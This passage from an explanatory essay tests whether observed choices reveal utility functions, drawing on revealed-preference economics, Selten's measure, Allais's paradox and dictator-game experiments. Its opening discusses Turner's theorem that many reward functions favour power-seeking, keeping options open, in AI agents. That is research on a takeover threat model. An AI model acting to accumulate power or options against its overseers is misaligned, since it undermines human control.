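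Turner's claim is about the total weight of a class, while Ngo's is about its simplest members. Freeman's two claims about contrived functions differ in the same way, and Carlsmith's warning against confusing the two kinds of claim applies here too.

Turner's theorem doesn't distinguish contrived goals from purposeful ones either. Keeping options open at the next step may be best under a goal defined by a table of recorded choices, and it may also be best under a preference for cherries. The theorem can be exact because its class of goals depends only on which act is best in one situation. Ngo's class is closer to what people mean by a strange or pointless goal, but he gives no rule for deciding which goals resemble squiggle-maximisation, so nobody could yet prove or refute his premise.

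A reader of Turner's post tried to use the theorem to compare the simplest members of different classes. The reader supposed that the simplest reward function overall is at least 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that matches human wishes. If the permutation adds 15 bits, the simplest power-seeking function would be at least 5 bits shorter than the one that matches human wishes. Turner pointed out that the simplest function is probably the constant one. Permuting equal rewards changes nothing, so the permuted function would still give every act the same value.

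The reader then suggested starting from the simplest function that isn't indifferent. This version works if that function falls into one of Turner's two classes and is more than C bits shorter than the function that matches human wishes. Even C = 100 would be small if human wishes took thousands of bits to describe. The theorem is therefore more informative for comparing power-seeking functions with very long ones than with functions that just favour another act. The classes in the reader's comparison overlap, though, because a function that matches human wishes may also favour keeping options open.

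### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Neither Turner nor Ngo measured which goals any real system tends to acquire, but other researchers have measured a preference for simplicity in neural networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment on networks that compute functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. When the experimenters set the networks' parameters at random, the probability of each function fell roughly by half for each extra bit of complexity, which they estimated with a method from file compression. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 by Mingard and colleagues, who also weakened the preference by changing how they set up the networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs.

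These results concern the rule by which a network turns inputs into outputs, which for an agent is its policy. A simple policy can be consistent with either a plain aim or a copying function about as short as the policy itself. The measurements therefore support Freeman's assumption that simplicity is a reasonable guide to behaviour, at least for some networks, but they don't show which goals are simple or whether the networks have goals.

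The measure of simplicity is also in dispute. *Solomonoff induction* rejects the suggestion that this bias approximates the universal prior, since every predictor favours what is simple by some measure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds no proof linking an individual network's simplicity to its success on new data. It also cites work in which a common type of network was nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.

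## What observed choices show

For any record of choices, some utility function over whole histories fits, but a claim about a smaller class of functions can turn out false if we choose the class before looking at the record. In *revealed-preference theory*, which studies what purchases reveal about preferences, economists usually admit only functions of the quantities a shopper takes home, and they assume that more is better. Utility then can't depend on the time of day, the prices or the order of the offers.

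### Two purchases that no increasing function fits

The guest also buys fruit by the kilo at a market, where he spends 6 euros a week. In the first week, apples cost 1 euro a kilo and bananas cost 2. In the second week, the prices are swapped. Both times he spends everything on the more expensive fruit, so he takes home 3 kilos of bananas in the first week and 3 kilos of apples in the second.

In the first week he could have had 6 kilos of apples, so a function that fits must rate 3 kilos of bananas at least as high. In the second week he could have had 6 kilos of bananas and took 3 kilos of apples. Since more is better, this gives:

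U(3 bananas) ≥ U(6 apples) > U(3 apples) ≥ U(6 bananas) > U(3 bananas)

No number is greater than itself, so no increasing function of apples and bananas fits. The guest may have had a good reason, such as a recipe for banana bread in the first week, and a function over histories could include the recipe. The restricted class omits the recipe, so two purchases can refute the whole class. The assumption that more is better also excludes the constant function, so economists can use weak consistency without every set of choices passing.

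*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces this kind of test to Paul Samuelson, who proposed the version for two purchases in 1938. Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains in 1950. Both assumed that the economist knows what a shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the realistic case of a finite list of purchases. Such a record contains a cycle if, at each purchase in some chain, the shopper could have afforded the next basket, and at the last purchase he could have afforded the first basket with money to spare. *Afriat's theorem* is that some increasing utility function fits the record if and only if it contains no such cycle.

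### The function that Afriat's theorem supplies

Suppose the guest had instead bought 4 kilos of apples and 1 of bananas in the first week, and 1 kilo of apples and 4 of bananas in the second. Each basket costs 6 euros at its own week's prices and 9 at the other's. He could never have afforded the other basket, so there is no cycle, and some function must fit. The usual proof of the theorem builds one out of the prices. For a kilos of apples and b kilos of bananas, it gives:

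U(a, b) = the smaller of (a + 2b) and (2a + b)

The two expressions give the basket's cost in the first week and in the second. In the first week, a + 2b is at most 6 for any basket the guest can afford, so none scores more than 6, and his own basket scores exactly 6. The same holds for the second week.

The function that Afriat's theorem supplies is contrived and usually clumsy. It generally needs another expression for each new purchase, so a year of weekly shopping could make it 52 expressions long. The theorem is about whether the class contains a function that fits, so it doesn't help to decide whether purposeful functions are shorter than contrived ones.

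The shorter function √a + √b also fits these two purchases. It describes a shopper who likes both fruits equally and values each extra kilo less than the one before. Someone who had never met the guest could have written it down. New prices can distinguish between the two functions. If apples cost 1 euro and bananas 3, the function built from the record implies that he will spend all 6 euros on apples. The shorter one implies that he will buy 4.5 kilos of apples and half a kilo of bananas.

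Economists often prefer to predict from the whole class of utility functions that fit the observed choices, rather than from one function. Suppose both fruits cost 1 euro a kilo in the third week and the guest spends 5 euros. If he bought only apples, he would be choosing 5 kilos of apples over a basket of 4 kilos of apples and 1 of bananas, which costs the same. But in the first week he paid 6 euros for that basket when 5 kilos of apples cost 5, so buying only apples in the third week would complete a cycle. The same reasoning excludes any purchase with more than 4 kilos of either fruit. The theory therefore predicts that he will buy between 1 and 4 kilos of apples, which is three fifths of the possible range, and any other purchase would contradict it.

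### Assumptions that cost nothing

Narrowing a class of utility functions doesn't always make it easier to refute. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains that whenever some increasing function fits a shopper's purchases, a continuous and concave one fits too. (Roughly, a function is concave if each extra kilo of a good adds less utility than the last.) Assuming concavity therefore narrows the class without ruling out any more purchases.

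Other assumptions do rule some out. One such assumption is that a shopper with twice the money would buy twice as much of everything at the same prices. A slightly looser version lets spending on each good rise with the budget in a straight line that need not start from zero. According to Crawford and De Rock, the looser version rules out nothing that Afriat's condition allows, as long as no two weeks have proportional prices.

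Missing information can also make the test impossible to fail. If an economist lacks either all the prices or all the quantities for one good, some values for the missing figures will always make the record pass. Suppose the guest who bought the more expensive fruit also bought one loaf of bread in the first week and two in the second, and nobody noted the price. If a loaf cost more than 3 euros in the first week, the money he spent that week wouldn't have covered the second week's shopping, and the contradiction disappears. Like the clock in Freeman's example of the well-timed sneeze, the missing price gives the observer something to adjust after the event.

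### Tests that almost nobody could fail

Even with complete data, passing Afriat's test may mean little. A shopper who divides 6 euros between the two fruits at random in each of the first two weeks, with every division equally likely, fails only by spending at least 4 euros on the dearer fruit both times. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the shopper passes eight times out of nine. If prices had stayed the same and only the budget had changed, nobody could have failed.

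Gary Becker suggested random spending as a benchmark in 1962, and Stephen Bronars used it in 1987 to measure how sensitive these tests are. Other benchmarks are possible, and a test that easily detects random spending may still miss people who are irrational in a more orderly way.

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) assume that purchases change smoothly with prices and income, at no more than a known rate, so they don't have to choose a benchmark. After enough purchases at randomly drawn prices, any smooth rule that fits the record must be close to the shopper's real rule everywhere. If the real rule is far from anything a utility maximiser would do, the record will then probably fail the test. Halving the departure one wants to detect multiplies the number of purchases their proof requires by 32 for two goods and by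 more than 8,000 for ten, apart from a slowly changing factor. Gauthier and colleagues describe these as mainly existence results, because an economist rarely knows how smooth somebody's purchases are.

The smoothness assumption excludes a shopper who behaves normally except when apples cost exactly 1.37 euros. Without it, no finite number of purchases could rule out such exceptions. The assumption therefore serves the same purpose as a prior that favours simple functions, but it restricts behaviour directly, without measuring the length of any program.

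### Selten's measure and the size of the target

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a correction for weak tests. Let r be the share of the observed records that fit a theory, and a the share of all possible records that would fit it. His measure of predictive success is:

m = r − a

The second term, a, is the fraction of all possible records that would fit the theory. If every possible record would fit, a is 1 and m can't be above zero. m is close to 1 only if nearly all the observed records fit the theory and only a small fraction of the possible ones would. It is below zero if people's choices fit the theory less often than chance would predict.

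Suppose 100 guests each choose between an apple and a banana, a banana and a cherry, and an apple and a cherry. Each guest's three choices can form one of eight possible records. Six of these agree with some ranking of the fruits, and the other two are circular, such as apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple. Suppose also that 90 guests choose in line with some ranking, including 50 whose ranking is "apple, banana, cherry".

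| Class of utility functions, fixed in advance | Guests who fit (r) | Possible records that fit (a) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function over histories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Any ranking of the three fruits | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| The ranking "apple, banana, cherry" | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The class that fits the fewest guests has the best score, because its target is so small.

The words "fixed in advance" are essential. If we scored the table utility function for one guest's three choices on that guest alone, r would be 1 and a only one eighth, so m would be 0.875. But had the guest chosen differently, the observer would have written a different function. The theory under test is therefore "some function made up to fit", which covers all eight records, so a is 1 and m is zero. Selten's measure thus quantifies Kennaway's complaint, as long as we count the records covered by every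 function the observer might have written.

The measure hardly distinguishes between small targets and tiny ones. A theory that one record in a thousand would fit scores at most 0.999. For the 20 fruits in the earlier example, a random record had a chance of about 2^(−129) of fitting some ranking, so that theory's maximum score is just under 1. The two maximum scores differ by only about 0.001, although the second theory rules out far more. On a logarithmic scale, the first target scores about 10 bits and the second 129. Selten derived his formula from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock point out that other axioms would lead to other formulas.

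Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's idea to household spending, using a large, nationally representative survey that followed Spanish consumers over time and covered a broad range of goods. They asked whether a high pass rate is a success for economic theory or a sign that almost any spending would pass. They concluded that the correction can radically change our view of how well the theory performs. For example, if 95% of shoppers in the fruit market passed a test that random shoppers pass eight times out of nine, the score would be only about 0.06.

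A high score would support the claim that increasing functions, as a class, predict people's spending better than chance. It would not show that any of these functions is short, because the quantity a depends on how many records the class covers, not on how long its programs are.

### Supermarket shoppers and laboratory subjects

Selten's measure rates a theory for a whole group of people. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for individuals. The test starts by assuming that a shopper ignores prices and rejects this assumption only on strong evidence. It uses an index, also due to Afriat, of how close a shopper's record comes to being rational. One minus the index is the fraction of each budget that we must allow the shopper to waste before the record counts as rational. A record that needs no such allowance has an index of 1. The guest who always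 bought the more expensive fruit could have had the other week's basket for half the money, so his index is 0.5.

Cherchye and colleagues next keep each week's budget but shuffle the mixes of goods between weeks, then recalculate the index. The guest who bought mostly the cheaper fruit had four times as many apples as bananas in the first week and the reverse in the second. If we swap the two mixes, he buys mostly the more expensive fruit and the index falls from 1 to about 0.67. If his mix had nothing to do with prices, both arrangements would have been equally likely. His real record has the higher index, but with only two weeks this could easily be luck. With seven weeks there are 5,040 arrangements, and a record that scores higher than nearly all of them is good evidence that he responds to prices as a utility maximiser would.

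They applied this to the food purchases of 494 American supermarket shoppers, recorded from 1991 to 1993 in 26 periods of four weeks. Of these shoppers, 416 (84.2%) failed the exact test, so Selten's measure with exact fit could be no higher than 0.158. Most failures were small, though. The average index was 0.95, which means that on average we need to allow only about 5% of each budget to be wasted.

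An index of 0.95 is weak evidence for utility maximisation by itself, because most shoppers did not stand out from the shuffled records. Only 10% did at the 1% significance level, which a shopper who ignores prices would reach by luck at most one time in a hundred, and 40% did at the 10% level. Cherchye and colleagues then tried a narrower class of functions, in which one good, such as money left over, always adds the same utility per unit. This class fitted much worse, with a median index of 0.84 instead of 0.97, but more shoppers stood out from the shuffled records.

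| Data and class of functions | Distinguishable at the 1% level | At the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket shoppers, any increasing function | 10% | 40% |
| Supermarket shoppers, narrower class | 24% | 49% |
| Laboratory, two goods | 72% | 88% |
| Laboratory, three goods | 83% | 94% |

The laboratory subjects each made 50 decisions about how to divide tokens. In the version with two goods, they divided the tokens between themselves and another person, at exchange rates that the experimenters varied. Demski would expect the much higher figures in the laboratory, since he thought that goals predict behaviour best when people have time to think about an unusual situation. But the laboratory data are also better suited to the test, because the subjects made about twice as many choices as the shoppers and faced more informative budgets. A shopper and a subject who were equally consistent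 could therefore get different results.

The low figure for supermarkets doesn't show that nine shoppers in ten behave randomly in Freeman's sense, so it is no evidence against Freeman's premise that human behaviour isn't random. Cherchye and colleagues call a shopper's behaviour random if the mix of goods doesn't depend on prices and income, and predictable behaviour can fit that definition. Suppose the guest always buys equal weights of apples and bananas, whatever they cost. We can predict his mix perfectly, and he has one of the shortest utility functions imaginable, "the smaller of a and b". But exchanging identical mixes between weeks changes nothing, so his real record can never do better than the shuffled ones, and the test can't distinguish him from a shopper who ignores prices.

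The figures suggest that a restricted class can describe many people's choices better than chance, and that a class that fits less closely may be more informative. They don't show how either class would fare under the universal prior, because nobody compared the lengths of the functions that fit with the lengths of copying functions.

### One utility function or many

These tests allow each shopper a separate utility function. Crawford and De Rock describe a 1995 American study that applied a stricter test, which requires a single function for everyone in the sample. The people in the sample did not share one, which is not very surprising, because one person with unusual enough tastes can make the test fail.

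Later researchers therefore looked for the largest group whose purchases a single function could explain, or for the smallest number of functions that could explain everyone's purchases. The second problem comes close to measuring description length. If eight functions were enough for a thousand households, three bits would identify each household's function, and the eight functions would have to be written out only once. A contrived function that fits one household's receipts would rarely fit another's, so including it would shorten the description very little. Data from many people can therefore provide evidence against contrived functions even when each person's record is short.

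Another difficulty is that households often contain several people. Each member may have a utility function even if no single function fits the household's joint spending. An observer who gave the household a single function might have to make it quite elaborate, even though two simple functions and a rule for sharing the budget would explain the spending more briefly.

### How flexible a theory is

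Selten's measure counts a record as fitting or not fitting. This suits Afriat's test, but many theories of choice contain adjustable numbers and fit every record to some degree. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure the *restrictiveness* of such a theory by fitting it to randomly generated data sets that meet a few mild conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. A theory that can fit almost any of these data sets well is not restrictive, however closely it fits real people's choices.

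As a simple example, suppose a record gives the share of his money that the guest spends on apples in each of two weeks, and that the hypothetical shares are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A theory with no adjustable number, "he always spends half", has an average squared error of 1/12. A theory with one adjustable number, "he spends the same share every week", has an average squared error of 1/24 when we choose the best number for each record. A theory with a separate number for each week, which is the numerical equivalent of a table utility function, has no error. If we divide each error by that of the first theory, the three have a restrictiveness of 1, 1/2 and 0.

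Fudenberg and colleagues applied their measure to two well-known models of behaviour. In *cumulative prospect theory*, people treat gains and losses differently and give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. In the other model, players in a game differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends this work in a way that is especially relevant to the universal prior. It separates the restrictiveness of a theory's formula from that of any distribution the theory includes over its adjustable numbers, which is a claim about which values are common. If one theory is a special case of another, the more general formula can never be the more restrictive. But a distribution that concentrates on a few values can make the general theory more restrictive overall. If all the weight is on a single value, the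 theory makes one exact prediction and is as restrictive as possible, whatever its formula.

Freeman's proposal combines a formula that excludes nothing with a distribution that favours short programs. The class of all computable functions over histories scores zero on Selten's measure, because every record fits. It could still score well on a measure that uses the distribution's weights, if people's behaviour mostly agreed with heavily weighted functions. An economist could test this with a computable stand-in for description length, although the result would hold only for that stand-in and its reference machine. A good result would support a simplicity prior over policies just as much, since short policies have short copying functions.

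### What an exception costs

Theorists who study choice between gambles have enlarged their class of functions when people's choices didn't fit it. Maurice Allais's example involves two decisions. In the usual dollar version, the first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

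No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices if people maximise its expected value. We can set the utility of nothing to 0. Preferring the certain million requires:

U(1 million) > 0.89 × U(1 million) + 0.10 × U(5 million)

This simplifies to 0.11 × U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(5 million). The second choice requires the opposite inequality, so this time no utilities for the two prizes, however unusual, fit both choices.

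One repair is to explain the exception by what people want, using more detailed outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than ordinary nothing, and a utility function that gives it a lower number fits both choices. Treating "an apple instead of a banana" as a separate outcome does the same for the guest who chose in a circle. Another repair is to keep the utility function and explain the exception by how people deal with chance. The planner then uses adjusted weights in place of the probabilities, and both choices can fit if the step from 99% to certainty counts for more than the step from 10% to 11%.

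Either repair adds bits to the description, and so does listing the exceptions. Suppose a person answers 1,000 questions about gambles, and a plain expected-utility function fits all but 50 answers. Specifying which 50 takes about 282 bits. Suppose also that a rule for adjusting probabilities takes 60 bits and explains 40 of the exceptions (both figures are invented). Specifying the remaining 10 takes about 78 bits, so the total falls from 282 to 138. The rule would lengthen the description if it explained only a single exception, which takes about 10 bits to specify. A rule of the same length that explained every exception would shorten the description if there were at least eight.

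This calculation makes precise Freeman's remark that the function must become "a bit contrived" in strange situations. We learn something about the person from a short rule that covers many exceptions, while a list of exceptions is a small table utility function added to a sensible one. The data determine how many exceptions there are and whether they follow a pattern.

Economists make similar comparisons with Selten's measure. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) developed a way to test expected utility against several looser theories, including one that adjusts probabilities and one that allows for disappointment. They used laboratory choices to compare the theories on pass rate, sensitivity and predictive success. A theory always fits at least as many people as any special case of it, so the stricter theory can score higher only because of the correction for target size.

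### A search among 476 utility functions

Most studies compare a handful of utility functions. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compared 476, all intended to describe how much people care about each other's gains. Participants played or watched *dictator games*, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players and the other has no say. After watching someone choose, participants predicted that person's next choice. The main experiment had 73 participants and 625 possible games, with payments from 1 to 5 points.

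To choose among the candidates, Stanley and colleagues used two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise each adjustable number. Under the milder score, an extra number is worth including only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Under the stricter one, the required factor is the square root of the number of observations, or about 32 for a thousand. The winning function has seven adjustable numbers, including ones for self-interest, concern for the other player, envy at getting less, guilt at getting more, and how steeply the value of a payment rises with its size.

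The winner was among the more complicated candidates that psychologists might think of, and it won despite the penalty. This is some evidence against the idea that one or two numbers can describe people's social preferences. According to the estimates, participants valued their own payments about three times as much as the other player's on average. About 27% gave a negative value to the other player's gains.

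This comparison uses only a very limited simplicity prior. Nine bits are enough to name one of the 476 functions, and the penalties count adjustable numbers but not the length of the formula. The list included no copying or table functions, so contrived functions were excluded without being tested, as with the four balloons in *Agents and Devices*. A seven-number function predicted better than the others on the list, for a small group of unpaid students in games without losses. The comparison also used a simplified model in which participants don't revise their beliefs as they watch, because the full model would have required too much computation.

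Stanley and colleagues fitted the functions to predictions, so their study is mainly about the functions that people attribute to one another. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people need shared assumptions to infer what others want, and a short list of motives such as self-interest, envy and guilt is a plausible example. This makes the study more relevant to Freeman's aim of helping people than a study of shopping would be, but it doesn't show whether people attribute the right motives to each other.

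In an earlier experiment with 83 participants, computer programs made the choices. The experimenters knew exactly what each program maximised, so inferences from the choices could be checked. Each program was utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic. A single choice often revealed little about which type a program was. For example, when one option gave the chooser 4 points more and the other player 2 points more, every type except the masochistic one took it, so a participant who saw this choice could exclude only one of the four types.

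In all eight kinds of game, the masochistic program always chose the option that was worse for itself, the exact opposite of what the selfish program chose. A selfish program that always picked wrongly would make the same choices. This second description is Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with two minus signs. The experimenters knew which description was correct because they had written the program. In the experiment between people, the estimated value of the participant's own payments was negative in about 16% of cases, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as masochism or self-sacrifice. That interpretation assumes a planner that mostly gets players what they want. Players who misunderstood the game and consistently chose the wrong option could have made the same choices.
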